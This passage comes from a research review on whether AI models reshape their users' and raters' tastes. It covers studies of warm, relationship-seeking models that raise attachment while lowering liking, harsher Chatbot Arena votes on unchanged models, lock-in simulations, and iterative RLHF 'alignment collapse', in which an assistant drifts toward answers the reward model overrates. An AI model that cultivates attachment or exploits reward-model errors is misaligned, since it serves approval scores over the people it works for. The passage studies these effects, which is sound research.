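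After each conversation, participants rated the model on 100-point scales. In the first session, they found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth, the gap was four points. Ratings of the warmer versions had fallen by about 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the colder ones had risen by 0.19. General boredom with the study would have lowered both, so it cannot explain the narrower gap. Participants rated the warmer and colder versions about equally helpful throughout.

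Attachment followed a different pattern. Participants' weekly ratings of how sad they felt when their conversations ended rose by an average of 1.9 points per week, and faster with warmer versions. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. This timing fits the GPT-4o protest, in which many people expressed their attachment only after OpenAI had removed the model.

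The warmer versions also increased participants' intention to seek AI companionship in future, by about six points relative to the colder ones. Participants were randomly assigned, so the models caused this difference, which is evidence that models can create a kind of taste in their users. The effect seems to take repeated use, since warmth had no clear effect on the same intention a month later in a separate group of 1,506 people who had a single conversation.

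Kirk and colleagues interpret these results as a split between liking, the pleasure of an experience, and wanting, the desire to continue or repeat it. They classify 23% of participants as wanting the AI more over the month while liking it less. That share alone is not evidence of a split, because their figures imply that wanting rose in about 68% of participants and liking fell in about 41%, so about 28% would have shown both changes if the two were unrelated. The comparison between versions is better evidence, although its statistical support is modest (one-sided p = 0.025). For every 23 people who used a warmer version instead of a colder one, about one more showed this pattern.

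Appeal and attachment both peaked with the vector at half its maximum strength, and fell with more warmth. The researchers also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and estimate that the typical 2025 model is about as warm as Llama with the vector at just over a quarter of its maximum. On that estimate, developers could still gain approval by making their models somewhat warmer.

### Liking an answer and missing a model

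Raters usually judge answers after a brief exchange, when warmth is most appealing. Kirk and colleagues conclude that training on such judgments overestimates how much people will like a relationship-seeking model in the long run. Raters who had already spent weeks with a warm assistant might reward warmth less, so the next round of training would push less towards it. But the trial measured how people's ratings of their own version changed. Participants did not choose between warm and cold answers, so the trial cannot show how much exposure would change a rater's choices.

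The protest is stronger evidence that users wanted GPT-4o than that they liked it. Someone may find its compliments tiresome and still be upset to lose it. This kind of attachment may have little effect on which answer a rater picks when comparing two anonymous answers to a tax question, because the rater has no history with either model and is not about to lose one.

Attachment to one model also differs from a taste for its prose. A user who just likes warm, chatty answers should be satisfied with any model that writes them equally well, but the user who missed Rui might reject a perfect imitation on learning that it ran on a different model. Only users with a taste for the prose would consistently prefer a successor that wrote like GPT-4o.

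Familiarity could still have made GPT-4o the standard by which users judged GPT-5. One protester compared using a new model to "meeting a new person". Researchers could test this by randomly assigning newcomers to use one of the two models for a few months, then asking them all to compare unlabelled answers from both. If familiarity matters, those who had used GPT-4o should choose its answers more often than those who had used GPT-5.

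Outsiders can no longer run this test on the model that the protesters lost. According to Wu, OpenAI removed the matching version for software developers four days after retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The most recent fixed version still available dates from November 2024. Votes on unchanged models at Chatbot Arena are another way to check whether people's standards change over time.

### Whether the complaints reached training

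OpenAI says that feedback from users who wanted GPT-4o back "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but it doesn't say how. It could have collected new ratings, told its raters to value warmth more, or given the finished models different instructions. It did the last of these at least once, on 22 January 2026, when it edited GPT-5.2 Instant's system prompt (text the model receives before each conversation) to make the model more conversational. Such an edit changes how a model writes without retraining it.

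People who complained to ChatGPT about GPT-5 may also have contributed to later training. In its notes on parental controls, OpenAI says parents can keep a teenager's conversations from being used to improve its models, which implies that other users' conversations can be used. But no source shows that the protesters' posts, conversations or ratings entered the training data of any later model, and the documented response consists of product decisions.

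Users can influence models more directly through product decisions than through approval training. A few thousand protesters would barely change an average over millions of ratings, but they can persuade a company to bring back a model or change the default tone for everyone. They can also get the company to consider their attachment to a model, which comparisons of anonymous answers mostly miss. If GPT-4o had taught its users to expect warmth, their protests could have led OpenAI to give GPT-5.1 some of GPT-4o's manner, even if no rater's taste had changed.

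The new tone controls could weaken the loop, because OpenAI no longer has to find one manner that suits everyone. But someone who selects the "Friendly" tone will read friendly prose every day, and if they later rate friendly answers highly, it will be hard to tell whether the setting shaped their taste or only reflected it.

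## Chatbot Arena: harsher votes on unchanged models

Users often complain that an assistant has got worse. Sometimes the company has changed the model, but users may also have come to expect more. To tell the two apart, researchers need people to keep judging an unchanged model without knowing which model it is. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1,260,967 blind votes on pairs of unchanged models from Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing assistants. Between May 2023 and August 2024, when the votes were cast, voters became steadily more likely to reject both answers.

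### Four buttons and a threshold

A visitor to Arena types a question and gets answers from two models. The site chooses the models and hides their names until the visitor has voted. The visitor can continue the conversation before clicking one of four buttons. Two pick a winner, the third declares a tie, and the fourth, "both are bad", rejects both answers. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that the site asks for comparisons because it would be hard to get so many different people to grade answers on a consistent scale. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Arena had collected over 3 million votes.

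The buttons record two kinds of judgment. Choosing between A and B is a relative judgment, which depends only on how the answers compare. "Both are bad" is an absolute judgment, because the voter has to compare the answers with some standard of their own. Chen and colleagues describe this standard as a threshold r, the quality an answer must reach before the voter accepts it. If the voter sees the answers as having qualities q(A) and q(B), then

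vote "both are bad" if the higher of q(A) and q(B) is below r

A voter rejects both answers if both fall below the voter's quality threshold, and otherwise picks the better one. Suppose answer A has a quality of 5 and answer B has a quality of 6. A voter with a threshold of 4 picks B, while a voter with a threshold of 7 rejects both, although both voters agree that B is better.

Even when the two models stay the same, "both are bad" votes can become more common for three reasons. Voters can raise their standards, they can look more closely and notice more flaws, or the answers can get worse, for example because the questions are harder. Chen and colleagues call voters pickier in either of the first two cases. The researchers cannot tell those two apart from the votes, so most of their tests concern the third.

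### Comparing each pair with itself

A frozen pair is two model versions that never change, so if people's verdicts on the pair change over time, the models are unlikely to be the cause. Chen and colleagues classified the 129 models on Arena by name. They kept 73 models with fixed, publicly available weights and 33 dated versions that companies publish as fixed, such as gpt-4-0613. They dropped 23 whose names could refer to a changing model, such as gemini-pro. This left 2,231 frozen pairs.

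The overall share of "both are bad" votes hardly changed between May 2023 (19.4%) and August 2024 (20.6%), even though the models on the site improved. An average model from the last month would be expected to score about 78% against an average one from the first. Harsher voting can offset this kind of improvement. Suppose voters would reject both answers from an old pair of models 20% of the time in 2023 and 30% of the time in 2024, but would reject both answers from a better pair 20% of the time in 2024. If the better pair has replaced the old one on the site, the overall share stays at 20%.

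Chen and colleagues therefore gave every pair its own baseline and estimated how much the share changed per month within pairs. The table shows the results in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. Decisive votes are those that pick one answer. The last row includes only pairs with a clear difference in strength, and the "stronger" model is the one with the higher rating over the whole period.

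| Verdict on frozen pairs | Average | Monthly change, whole period | Monthly change, 2024 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are bad | 17.1% | +1.71 (0.18) | +1.91 (0.23) |
| One answer is better | 63.9% | −1.62 (0.14) | −1.96 (0.16) |
| Tie | 19.0% | −0.09 (0.22) | +0.05 (0.29) |
| Stronger model's share of decisive votes | 66.7% | +0.13 (0.13) | 0.00 (0.13) |

The standard errors allow for events that affect the whole site in a given week. Without that allowance, the first would be 0.07 instead of 0.18, which would make the result look far more certain than it is.

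Voters cast 92% of these votes in 2024, and the typical vote was on a pair that was on the site for only about two months, so the long trend comes from many short, overlapping series. Multiplying 1.71 points per month by 15 months would overstate the total rise. Estimated month by month, the share for the same pairs was 17.8 points higher in August 2024 than in May 2023, or about 1.2 points per month.

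A simpler check uses the fourteen model pairs that had at least 50 votes in both May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. The share of "Both are bad" votes rose in all fourteen, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%. The later votes came about 5.3 months after the earlier ones, so the share rose by about 1.5 points per month. The pairs include some of the strongest models of 2023, such as gpt-4-0613 and claude-2.0, so voters weren't just judging weak models more harshly.

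### Did the ranking stay the same?

When voters picked a winner, they favoured the stronger model about as often in August 2024 as they had in January. The 95% interval for the total change is −1.9 to +1.9 points. Over the same period, "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points.

The claim that relative judgments held steady is well supported only for 2024. In the early months of the 2023 data, the stronger model's share of decisive votes fell as much as 9.4 points below its May 2023 level. From December 2023 onwards, it stayed 4 to 6 points below that level. Few people voted in those early months, and they compared only a small set of models, so May 2023 may be an unusual baseline. But if the fall was real, voters had become less able to tell good answers from bad or had started to value something else.

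### Questions, servers and buttons

Voters may have started asking harder questions as they learned what assistants could do. Arena's public vote log contains no text, but it records each question's language and length, whether it involved code or maths, and seven labels for features such as complexity. An AI model assigned these labels to questions from both years by the same criteria. Adjusting for question and conversation features lowers the monthly rise only slightly, from 1.71 to 1.57 points. Among easy one-turn questions in English, the rise was 1.30 points.

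Unrecorded differences between questions could still matter, because the recorded ones explain only about 2% of the variation in votes within pairs. Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly rise assuming that unrecorded features biased the trend as strongly as the recorded ones. The rise would fall to 0.98 points if all question features together could explain 10% of the variation, and to zero only if they could explain 23%. A better test would use identical questions. The nearest available group, questions marked as very common in the log, gave a similar rise of 1.61 points, but the standard error was 0.96, so this rise could easily be due to chance.

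A company can also run a fixed model differently, for example with new instructions or a lower limit on answer length. Such changes would often affect how much the model writes. Chen and colleagues checked 40 models and found eight whose answers stayed about the same length. When two of these eight were paired, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.16 points per month. It rose by 1.41 in pairs of dated OpenAI and Anthropic models and by 2.12 in pairs of open-weight models. Voters rejected some groups more often to begin with, so the relative increases were closer, at between 9% and 11% of each group's average per month.

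Arena's programmers also edited the voting page's code 56 times during the study. If jumps at those edits caused the rise, it should disappear when votes are compared only with others cast between the same two edits. It shrank to 1.03 points per month but remained statistically significant. When the researchers split the study only at the eleven largest edits, the rise was 2.61 points per month. The direction of the trend is therefore much better established than its size.

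On 7 August 2024, traffic rose by nearly a third and the share of "both are bad" votes jumped about 9 points almost at once. That is too sudden to be a gradual change in standards, and may reflect a different group of voters. Without the final week, the monthly rise in that share is 1.56 points.

Careless voting is a weaker explanation. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) lists apathetic voters, who click more or less at random, among the weaknesses of open voting sites. Some newer sites try to screen them out. *RSI Arena* (2026), for example, counts a vote only if the voter had time to read both answers. But if more people had been clicking the four buttons at random in 2024, ties would also have become more common and the stronger model's share would have moved towards 50%, and neither happened.

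### The same voters and the newcomers

Some of the people voting in 2024 were not voting in 2023. If early users were enthusiasts and later ones sceptics, the average vote could have become harsher without anyone changing their mind. Chen and colleagues tested this by comparing each voter's earlier and later votes. Among the 24,508 voters seen over at least a month, "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points per month. For votes by the same voter on the same pair, cast more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30, though with a larger standard error of 0.68.

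Newcomers also became harsher. Again comparing votes on the same pair, the chance that a person's first recorded vote was "both are bad" rose by 1.25 percentage points for each month later they arrived. These people had not voted on Arena before, so practice on the site cannot explain their higher standards. They may have used better assistants elsewhere, or they may just have been a more critical group.

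The division between newcomers and returning voters is imperfect because the log lists voters by a code based on their network address. A family or office can count as one voter, and someone who votes from a new address counts as a newcomer, so some of the newcomers were probably returning voters. This matters less for the comparison of voters with themselves, because the problem could produce a steady rise only through a consistent change in who used each address.

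### Why familiar quality disappoints

Chen and colleagues interpret the rise through adaptation-level theory, which the psychologist Harry Helson set out in 1964. According to this theory, people judge each new thing against a reference that combines their past experiences. As those experiences improve, the reference rises, and something that hasn't changed seems worse.

In a simplified version, a person's reference is the average quality of the answers they have read. After 100 answers of quality 5, the reference is 5. One answer of quality 9 raises it only to about 5.04, but another 99 like it raise it to 7. An answer of quality 6, which would have pleased the person before, now seems poor.

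If the reference works this way, one strong answer should have little effect on the next vote. Chen and colleagues could test this because the site, not the voter, chose the models in each comparison. On the rating scale they used, a model rated 100 points above another is expected to score about 64% against it. For every 100 points added to the rating of the better model in a voter's previous comparison, the chance of a "both are bad" vote in the next one fell by 0.11 percentage points (standard error 0.09). When the researchers compared each voter's votes with that same voter's other votes, it fell by 0.25 points, so people were slightly milder after seeing a stronger model. The results show no sign of a momentary contrast effect, in which a good answer makes the next one look worse. However, the test covers only the previous comparison, and a whole afternoon with strong models might have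 more effect.

Research on computer-generated speech shows why the distinction matters. Listeners often rate how natural a voice sounds on a scale from 1 to 5. In *Back to the Future*, Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022) had people rate speech systems from 2013 alongside modern ones. The old systems scored one point lower than they had originally, but their order stayed the same. In *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) then ran new tests with smaller and smaller sets of the best systems. One system's score fell by 1.28 points when it was among the worst of a very good set.

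Listeners in speech tests tend to use the whole rating scale whatever they hear, so a system's score can fall sharply without any lasting change in taste. Arena voters press buttons instead of rating answers on a scale, and in a frozen pair the competing answer always comes from the same model. A lasting change in standards is therefore a better explanation for Arena's harsher votes than for the lower scores in speech tests.

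Absolute ratings don't always drift. *MOS vs. AB* (Camp, Kenter and colleagues, 2023) repeated a set of Google's listening tests within about a year and found almost no average change in absolute scores. Direct comparisons were still more reliable for telling two systems apart, with a correlation of 0.975 between original and repeated results, compared with 0.835 for differences between separately measured absolute scores. Relative judgments can therefore be more reliable even where standards aren't rising.

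### Re-anchoring the votes

If voters become harsher towards all models at once, votes on some models can be used to correct votes on others. Chen and colleagues call this re-anchoring. They tested it on 18 frozen models that each had at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. For each model, they

1. set aside every pair that included it,
2. used the remaining frozen pairs to estimate how much more common "both are bad" was in each month,
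3. subtracted those monthly changes from the votes on the model's own pairs, and
4. measured whatever trend was left.

Suppose people reject both answers in 15% of a model's pairs in January and 22% in June, a rise of 7 points. If the rate in pairs without that model rises by 6 points over the same period, only 1 point of the apparent decline is specific to that model's pairs.

Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models seemed to be getting significantly worse, with an average rise of 1.40 points per month. After it, the average rise was 0.19 points per month. Three models still had a significant rise, and one had a significant fall. A company watching only its own model's votes would have seen a decline, most of which was common to all the models.

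The correction works for any cause that affects all models alike. If they all faced harder questions in June than in January, re-anchoring would correct for that too. So its success is good evidence against separate changes to individual models, but little evidence that the voters changed rather than the questions. Chen and colleagues note that a site could have people repeatedly judge a fixed set of questions and answers, which would deal with both problems. They also recommend reporting the uncorrected figures, because if people now need more from assistants than they used to, a site shouldn't correct for that.

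### Harder to please, but no fonder of AI style

Among these cases, the Arena votes are the best evidence that people's judgments of unchanged models can drift over more than a year, and that researchers can measure the drift. The votes do not establish whether the models caused it. The log does not record how much AI text voters had read, and the average strength of the models on the site rose almost exactly in step with the calendar. Press coverage and advertising could also have raised expectations over the same months. There is also no unexposed group for comparison, because Arena opened several months after ChatGPT and any voter could already have used it. Chen and colleagues propose an experiment that would vary people's exposure to stronger and weaker AI before they judge the same saved answers.

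If better assistants did raise voters' standards, earlier models would have affected later judges, but not by teaching them to like what assistants write. People who have learned to like bullet points should favour answers that contain them, whereas Arena voters simply became harder to please. If anything, higher standards put a model that repeats its predecessor's habits at a disadvantage, because answers that once satisfied people no longer do.

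Voters' taste for AI style could be growing even if the stronger model's average share of decisive votes stays the same. If voters came to like chatty answers, the stronger model's share might rise from 67% to 72% in a pair where it is the chatty one, and fall from 67% to 62% in a pair where the weaker model is. The average over the two pairs would stay at 67%, even though the change in taste had moved each share by five points.

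The log has no answer text, but it records the length of every answer, so researchers could check whether voters developed a taste for long answers. If they did, the wordier model in a frozen pair should have won increasingly often. Chen and colleagues used length to check whether models had changed and to adjust for differences between answers, but not to track changes in taste. To study other habits, such as flattery or favourite words, researchers would need to match the votes to the answer text.

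### Which judgments reach training

Approval training relies heavily on choices between answers, which are the judgments that held steady in 2024. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the gap between two rewards, so a reward model fitted only to such choices would learn the same preferences from stricter raters, as long as they still chose the same winners.

Rising standards can still affect the result if the developer includes votes that reject both answers. Chen and colleagues, for instance, counted ties and "both are bad" votes as half a win for each side when they calculated the models' ratings. Suppose 60% of votes are decisive and the stronger model wins two-thirds of them. Its overall score is 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 60%. If a tenth of all votes then move from decisive to "both are bad", the score falls to about 58.3%. The gap in reward shrinks by about a sixth, from 0.41 to 0.34,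 even though voters who pick an answer still prefer the stronger model two-thirds of the time. Training would then push the next model less strongly towards the better kind of answer.

Some feedback is absolute, such as a thumbs-up or a contractor's judgment that an answer is acceptable. Chen and colleagues warn that such labels from different periods reflect different standards. Mixing them could even preserve an old style that nobody especially likes. Suppose raters approved 80% of a 2023 model's answers, but in 2024 they approved only 70% of equally good answers in a newer style. A reward model trained on both sets of labels without their dates may learn that the old style is better, because most examples of that style were judged when raters were more lenient.

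A relative preference that looks steady on Arena may still change enough to affect training. A rise of 1.9 points, the upper limit of the interval for 2024, would take the stronger model's share from 66.5% to 68.4%. If raters' preference for some style grew by that much, the reward gap would widen by about 0.09. With λ at 0.05 in the formula for approval training, the odds of that style in the next model would be more than five times what they would have been without the change.

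It is unknown whether any of these votes changed a model. Chiang and colleagues promised to release more than 100,000 votes as a public dataset, and Arena works with several leading developers, but the study does not trace the harsher votes into any model's training. For future data, Chen and colleagues suggest asking raters which answer in each pair is better and, separately, whether each is acceptable. A developer could then train on the preferences and use the acceptability ratings to check whether raters' standards had moved.

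## A simulation in which models and tastes change together

Wei and colleagues modeled the whole loop mathematically, proved some results about where the loop ends up, and ran the model with small image and text generators. Because the users in these runs were simulated, the work shows what would follow if exposure changed people's tastes in one particular way, but gives no evidence that exposure does so.

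### One round of the loop

In each round, the model offers a user K outputs and the user keeps one. The kept outputs become training data for the next model. The user's taste then moves partway towards the new model's typical output.

Taste is a list of numbers, w, with one number for each feature that users might care about, such as formality or humour. Each output x has a matching list of its own features. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the output's reward, r(x). The chance that the user keeps x is

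P(keep x) = exp(τ × r(x)) / (sum of exp(τ × r) over all K outputs)

The sharpness τ (tau) sets how consistently users pick what they like best. With two outputs and a sharpness of 1, the probability of each choice is given by the Bradley–Terry formula.

The second equation gives the share of each output in what the new model produces:

p_new(x) = (1 − η) × p_ref(x) + η × p_old(x) × H(x)

Here η (eta) is the synthetic share, the fraction of the training data that users selected from the model's own output. The rest is reference data, which the developer collects independently of the current model, and p_ref(x) is the share of x in it. H(x) is the factor by which selection multiplies x's share. It cannot exceed K, so with two candidates selection can at most double an output's share in a round. When K is very large, H(x) is exp(τ × r(x)) divided by its average over the model's output. *Self-Consuming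 Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) derives this step for users whose taste never changes.

Wei and colleagues add a third equation, which lets taste move:

w_new = (1 − a) × w_old + a × (average features of the new model's output)

The rate a lies between 0 and 1. At 0, taste is fixed, and at 1, users like whatever the latest model produces and forget everything earlier. Any rate above 0 makes the model performative, since its release changes the choices used to train its successor.

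The loop has no reward model, because each new model imitates the outputs that users kept, but it is still close to approval training. Ferbach and colleagues show that when taste is fixed, K is very large and there is no reference data, t rounds of selection and retraining give the same result as one round of approval training with the penalty weight λ set to 1/t. At a sharpness of 1, an ordinary round of approval training with λ = 0.05 therefore moves a model as far as 20 rounds of selection.

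### Two styles, worked through

The numbers in this illustration are invented. A model writes in style A 10% of the time and style B 90% of the time. Users' taste is 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B, the sharpness is 1, K is very large, and there is no reference data. Given one answer in each style, these users would pick A 52.5% of the time. Their preference is about as slight as the one for word-heavy abstracts in Juzek and Ward's experiment.

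If taste stays fixed, the reward gap is always 0.1, so the odds of A rise by about 10.5% each round (a factor of exp(0.1)). A overtakes B after 22 rounds, and B's probability eventually approaches zero.

Now suppose taste moves at a rate of a = 0.3. After one round, the model writes A 10.9% of the time. The new taste for A is 0.7 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.109, or about 0.42, which leaves 0.58 for B. Users now prefer B, so selection also favours B, and A never recovers.

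| Round | Share of A, fixed taste | Share of A, a = 0.3 | Taste for A, a = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 0.55 |
| 1 | 10.9% | 10.9% | 0.42 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 9.4% | 0.32 |
| 5 | 15.5% | 2.3% | 0.14 |
| 10 | 23.2% | 0.03% | 0.02 |
| 20 | 45.1% | almost 0% | almost 0 |

B wins because users see so much of it, even though they liked it less at first. As their taste shifts, their average reward rises from 0.46 toward the maximum of 1. It would have reached only 0.55 if their taste had stayed fixed. Judged by their original taste, though, a model that writes only B scores 0.45, slightly less than the model they started with. A developer who tracked only approval would see higher scores when users lost their original preference than when they got what they first wanted.

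The outcome depends on whether taste or the model changes faster. With a at 0.01, A climbs to about 18% of the output by round 14 before taste shifts against it. With a at 0.003, A wins. Stronger training also helps A. If each round were approval training with λ at 0.05, starting from the previous model, A would jump from 10% to 45% in the first round. Taste for A would then still be about 0.52, and A would win even with a at 0.3.

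Nobody appears to have measured the value of a for AI style, and the result of the picture game with synonyms cannot be converted into a rate per model generation. The equation also assumes that taste always moves towards the model's output. Wei and colleagues discuss variants in which users respond less to content that is far from their taste, but none of these variants includes users who grow tired of a style and turn away from it, as many writers seem to have done with "delve".

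### When lock-in is certain

Without reference data, the model stops changing only when everything it produces earns the same reward. The whole loop can stop changing, for example, when the model produces only one output and taste has settled on it. Wei and colleagues prove that any output can be this end point, so the equations do not favour good styles over bad ones.

The lock-in theorem gives conditions under which a particular output is certain to take over. Let γ (gamma) be the smallest margin by which that output beats any rival once taste has fully aligned with it. Taste must start within a distance of γ/4 from the output's features, and the rivals' combined share of what the model produces must start below γ/8. Two further limits on the rivals' share matter only in some cases. When these conditions hold, the rivals' share shrinks towards zero by at least a constant factor each round,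 and taste settles on the winning output.

The theorem requires a large initial advantage. For two styles with no features in common, γ is 1, so the winner must begin with more than 87.5% of the output and a taste of at least 0.82. In the illustration, B meets both conditions only from round 5. The theorem therefore does not cover the earlier rounds, in which B overcomes the users' preference for A. That result comes from working through the equations. The paper's summary, that an output with an initial advantage eventually dominates, is broader than the theorem.

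The theorem also requires the winner to differ from every rival in some feature that users care about. If a user cares only about tone, "sofa" and "couch" may have identical features, in which case selection cannot eliminate either one.

### The image runs, and how little taste moved

Wei and colleagues tested the loop on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and frogs. In each round, an image generator produced 10,000 pictures, a program simulating users selected 5,000 of them, and the researchers trained the generator further on those. The simulated users' taste was based on features from an image classifier, so it was in effect a preference among the ten classes.

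When users initially liked only airplanes and there was no reference data, airplanes rose from about 10% of the output to over 95% in 20 rounds. Cats similarly came to dominate the output when users initially liked only cats. Another kind of image generator changed more slowly, reaching about 58% to 59% airplanes after ten rounds in each of three runs. In a text version with the language model GPT-2 and four news topics, sports rose above 90% of the output in ten rounds.

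These runs provide little evidence about changing taste, because taste hardly changed in them. The rate a was 0.01, so about 82% of the original taste remained after 20 rounds (0.99²⁰). Ferbach and colleagues had already found the same kind of takeover with taste held fixed. Their users also favoured airplanes, and within ten rounds the generator produced almost nothing else. Lock-in alone is therefore not evidence that a model has changed anyone's taste.

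Wei and colleagues also tried faster rates. With a at 0.3, taste first drifted towards the even mix that the model was producing, which weakened selection, and then returned to airplanes as they became more common. Changing taste slowed the takeover, but in every takeover they report, the winning class was the one users had preferred from the start. No run reproduces the reversal in the two-style illustration, the result that would most worry a developer who relies on approval.

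The simulated users were also far more decisive than real raters. The main runs used a sharpness of 5, at which a user who likes only airplanes picks one over a cat more than 99% of the time. At a sharpness of 1, the same user picks the airplane 73% of the time, and the mix of classes was still close to even after 20 rounds. Preferences about writing style are usually closer to a sharpness of 1. Approval training can compensate by magnifying weak preferences, but the image runs did not include it.

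A second experiment by Ferbach and colleagues is closer to what may happen with style. They rewarded pictures that the classifier could identify confidently, whatever the class. Some classes are easier to identify than others, and the mix of classes became more and more uneven. Raters who reward clear answers might likewise spread a turn of phrase that tends to appear in them.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* simulates people with language models instead of lists of numbers. In its simulation, 100 copies of a small model held opinions on a contested topic and repeatedly consulted an "authority" that, unknown to them, only summarised the group's own views. In one run, the opinions began in two opposing camps and were tightly bunched after 200 rounds. But the researchers had told the copies how much to trust the authority, so the response to exposure was again an assumption.

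### Reference data as a remedy

Wei and colleagues' other main theorem says that enough reference data removes the dependence on starting points. If the synthetic share η is small enough, the loop has exactly one resting point, and both the model and users' taste approach it from anywhere. The condition is

η × (L_p + 2 × L_w) < 1

where L_p = 2e^(2τ) × (2 + e^(2τ)) and L_w = 2τ × e^(4τ). L_p is an upper limit on how strongly a change in the current model can affect the selected data, and L_w does the same for a change in taste. If both effects are weak enough, any two versions of the loop grow more alike each round.

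The synthetic share that the condition allows shrinks extremely fast as sharpness rises. It is about 0.28% at a sharpness of 1 and roughly one part in ten billion at the sharpness of 5 used in the experiments. The researchers' test used 10%, about a billion times more than the proof covers.

They point out that these are worst-case limits and that larger shares may work in practice. A direct calculation for the two-style case supports this. If the reference data are half A and half B and K is very large, the loop has a single resting point whenever η is below 1/(1 + τ/2). This threshold is 67% at a sharpness of 1 and 29% at a sharpness of 5. At least in this simple case, the theorem's conclusion seems to hold for shares well above those its proof covers.

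The experiment is a weak test. Reference data, split evenly among the ten classes, made up 90% of the training data, so the output stayed close to even whether users began by liking airplanes or cats. Even if users had kept only airplane pictures, airplanes would have made up just 19% of the training data. The theorem also implies that the two groups' tastes should end up the same, but the runs were too short to show this, because after 20 rounds each group still had about 82% of its original taste.

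Having a single resting point also has a drawback for users, because their taste ends up matching the model's average output, whatever they liked at the start. In the two-style case with evenly split reference data, people who began by loving A and people who began by loving B all end up indifferent between the two. In this model, whoever chooses the reference data largely determines what people come to like. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the method could suppress content as well as preserve it, and they call for developers to be open about which features they choose to protect.

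### Choosing the reference data

The researchers also worked out how to protect rare kinds of output at low cost. In their example, frogs, horses, ships and trucks must each make up at least 8% of the output, but pictures of them cost 25 to 30 times as much to collect as pictures of airplanes or cars. The researchers assume the worst case, in which users keep none of the protected pictures, so each protected class's 8% of a training batch must come entirely from the reference data. If reference data make up 33% of the batch, each protected class must make up about 24% of the reference data.

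| Reference data | Synthetic share | Cost per round | Lowest protected class after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even mix | 50% | 41,000 | 5.9% (ships) |
| Even mix | 20% | 65,600 | 9.7% (ships) |
| Designed mix | 67% | 44,043 | 8.4% (frogs) |

The designed mix cost about a third less than the even mix that also met the target. The true saving may be smaller, because the comparison has no even mix with a synthetic share between 20% and 50%. One at 40% would have cost 49,200 and might have met the target. The designed mix also contained no birds, cats, deer or dogs. A designed mix protects only what someone has thought to name, which is a serious limit for writing style, because few people could list the habits they would miss.

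The method fell short with text. The goal was to keep world news at 15% of GPT-2's output. The designed mix reached 14% and the even mixes reached 12%, but the designed mix had a higher cost. GPT-2 did not reproduce the proportions in its training data even when all of it was reference data, so the researchers had already raised the target in their calculation.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that a limited amount of real data did not protect a similar loop when some selections were deliberately misleading.

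### Whether the reference data stay independent

The theorem assumes that the reference data never change. CIFAR-10 meets this assumption because its pictures were collected long before the experiment. For an assistant, the reference data would probably include recent writing by people who have been reading AI text. Podcast speakers picked up some of the words ChatGPT uses unusually often, so newly collected prose may already reflect some of the AI influence it is meant to counteract.

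Suppose 90% of the training data comes from human writers, but they take half of their style from the latest model. Only 45% of the training data is then independent of the model. In the two-style case at a sharpness of 5, the loop would still have a single resting point. That would change only once writers took about 72% of their style from the model. Partial influence on writers therefore weakens the remedy but does not necessarily make it fail.

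Developers could use text from before ChatGPT, which its style cannot have affected, but that supply is limited and gets more out of date every year. Adding this text to the stage at which a model imitates sample answers also would not change the choices of raters who have come to like AI style, and those choices would still enter the reward model. For that step, old human judgments would be a closer equivalent of reference data than old text.

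### A loop that goes wrong with fixed taste

Repeated training can also drift away from what people want even when their taste never changes. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, study the common practice of retraining the reward model on answers from the latest assistant. If the reward model overrates long lists, training pushes the assistant towards them. New human ratings may correct the error, but by then the assistant has shifted to other kinds of answer that the reward model has had little training on and may also overrate. In some cases, retraining on such a narrow set of answers reinforces the errors. The researchers call this failure alignment collapse.

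In this account, an answer matters twice. It earns a score now, and once it enters the training data, it changes the scores that the reward model will give later. Ordinary training ignores the later effect. Gauthier and colleagues derive a term for it and add an approximation of that term to the training objective:

correction = −(score − true value) × (how strongly training on the answer would change its own score)

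The correction makes overrated answers less attractive and underrated answers more attractive. Since nobody knows an answer's true value, a second version of the correction estimates the error from the reward model's latest update. If an answer's score has just fallen, its earlier score was probably too high.

In a small artificial task, ordinary training settled far from the best answer when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted. A larger reward model mostly solved the problem. Keeping every past rating also helped, but keeping only the latest 500 did not help reliably.

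The researchers also trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model with and without the corrections, then compared the resulting models' answers to 817 questions designed to elicit false claims. Excluding ties, the model trained with the known-value correction beat the ordinarily trained model in 63% of comparisons. The model trained with the estimated correction won 55%, with 374 ties excluded, and the evidence for that advantage is marginal (one-sided p = 0.029). Language models supplied both the training preferences and the final verdicts, so the experiment does not show that people would prefer the corrected answers.

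Alignment collapse and model-made taste can look alike, since in both cases scores rise while the assistant moves away from what people originally wanted, but they call for different remedies. Keeping all the old ratings makes sense if taste is fixed, but it brings back the problem of mixed standards if taste has changed. The correction is also limited when taste changes, because it depends on a gap between an answer's score and its value to people. If people come to like the overrated answers, that gap closes even though the answers haven't improved.

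Fresh human ratings can reveal alignment collapse, because people will reject answers that the reward model scores highly. They would not reveal the change in the two-style illustration, because users would truthfully say that they prefer B.

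## Telling taste made by models from ordinary change in taste

Raters' tastes can also change for reasons unrelated to assistants. Younger raters replace older ones, fashions in prose change, and people start asking different kinds of questions. Votes on frozen pairs can show how far judgments have drifted in total, and re-anchoring can correct for the drift, but neither shows what caused it. To work out how much of the drift models caused, researchers need to know how strongly the model people have been using affects their judgments.

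### Estimating the models' influence from a series

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows how to calculate this response from the predictions of a few successive models, if some strong assumptions hold. He divides the judgment that people can be expected to give into two parts:

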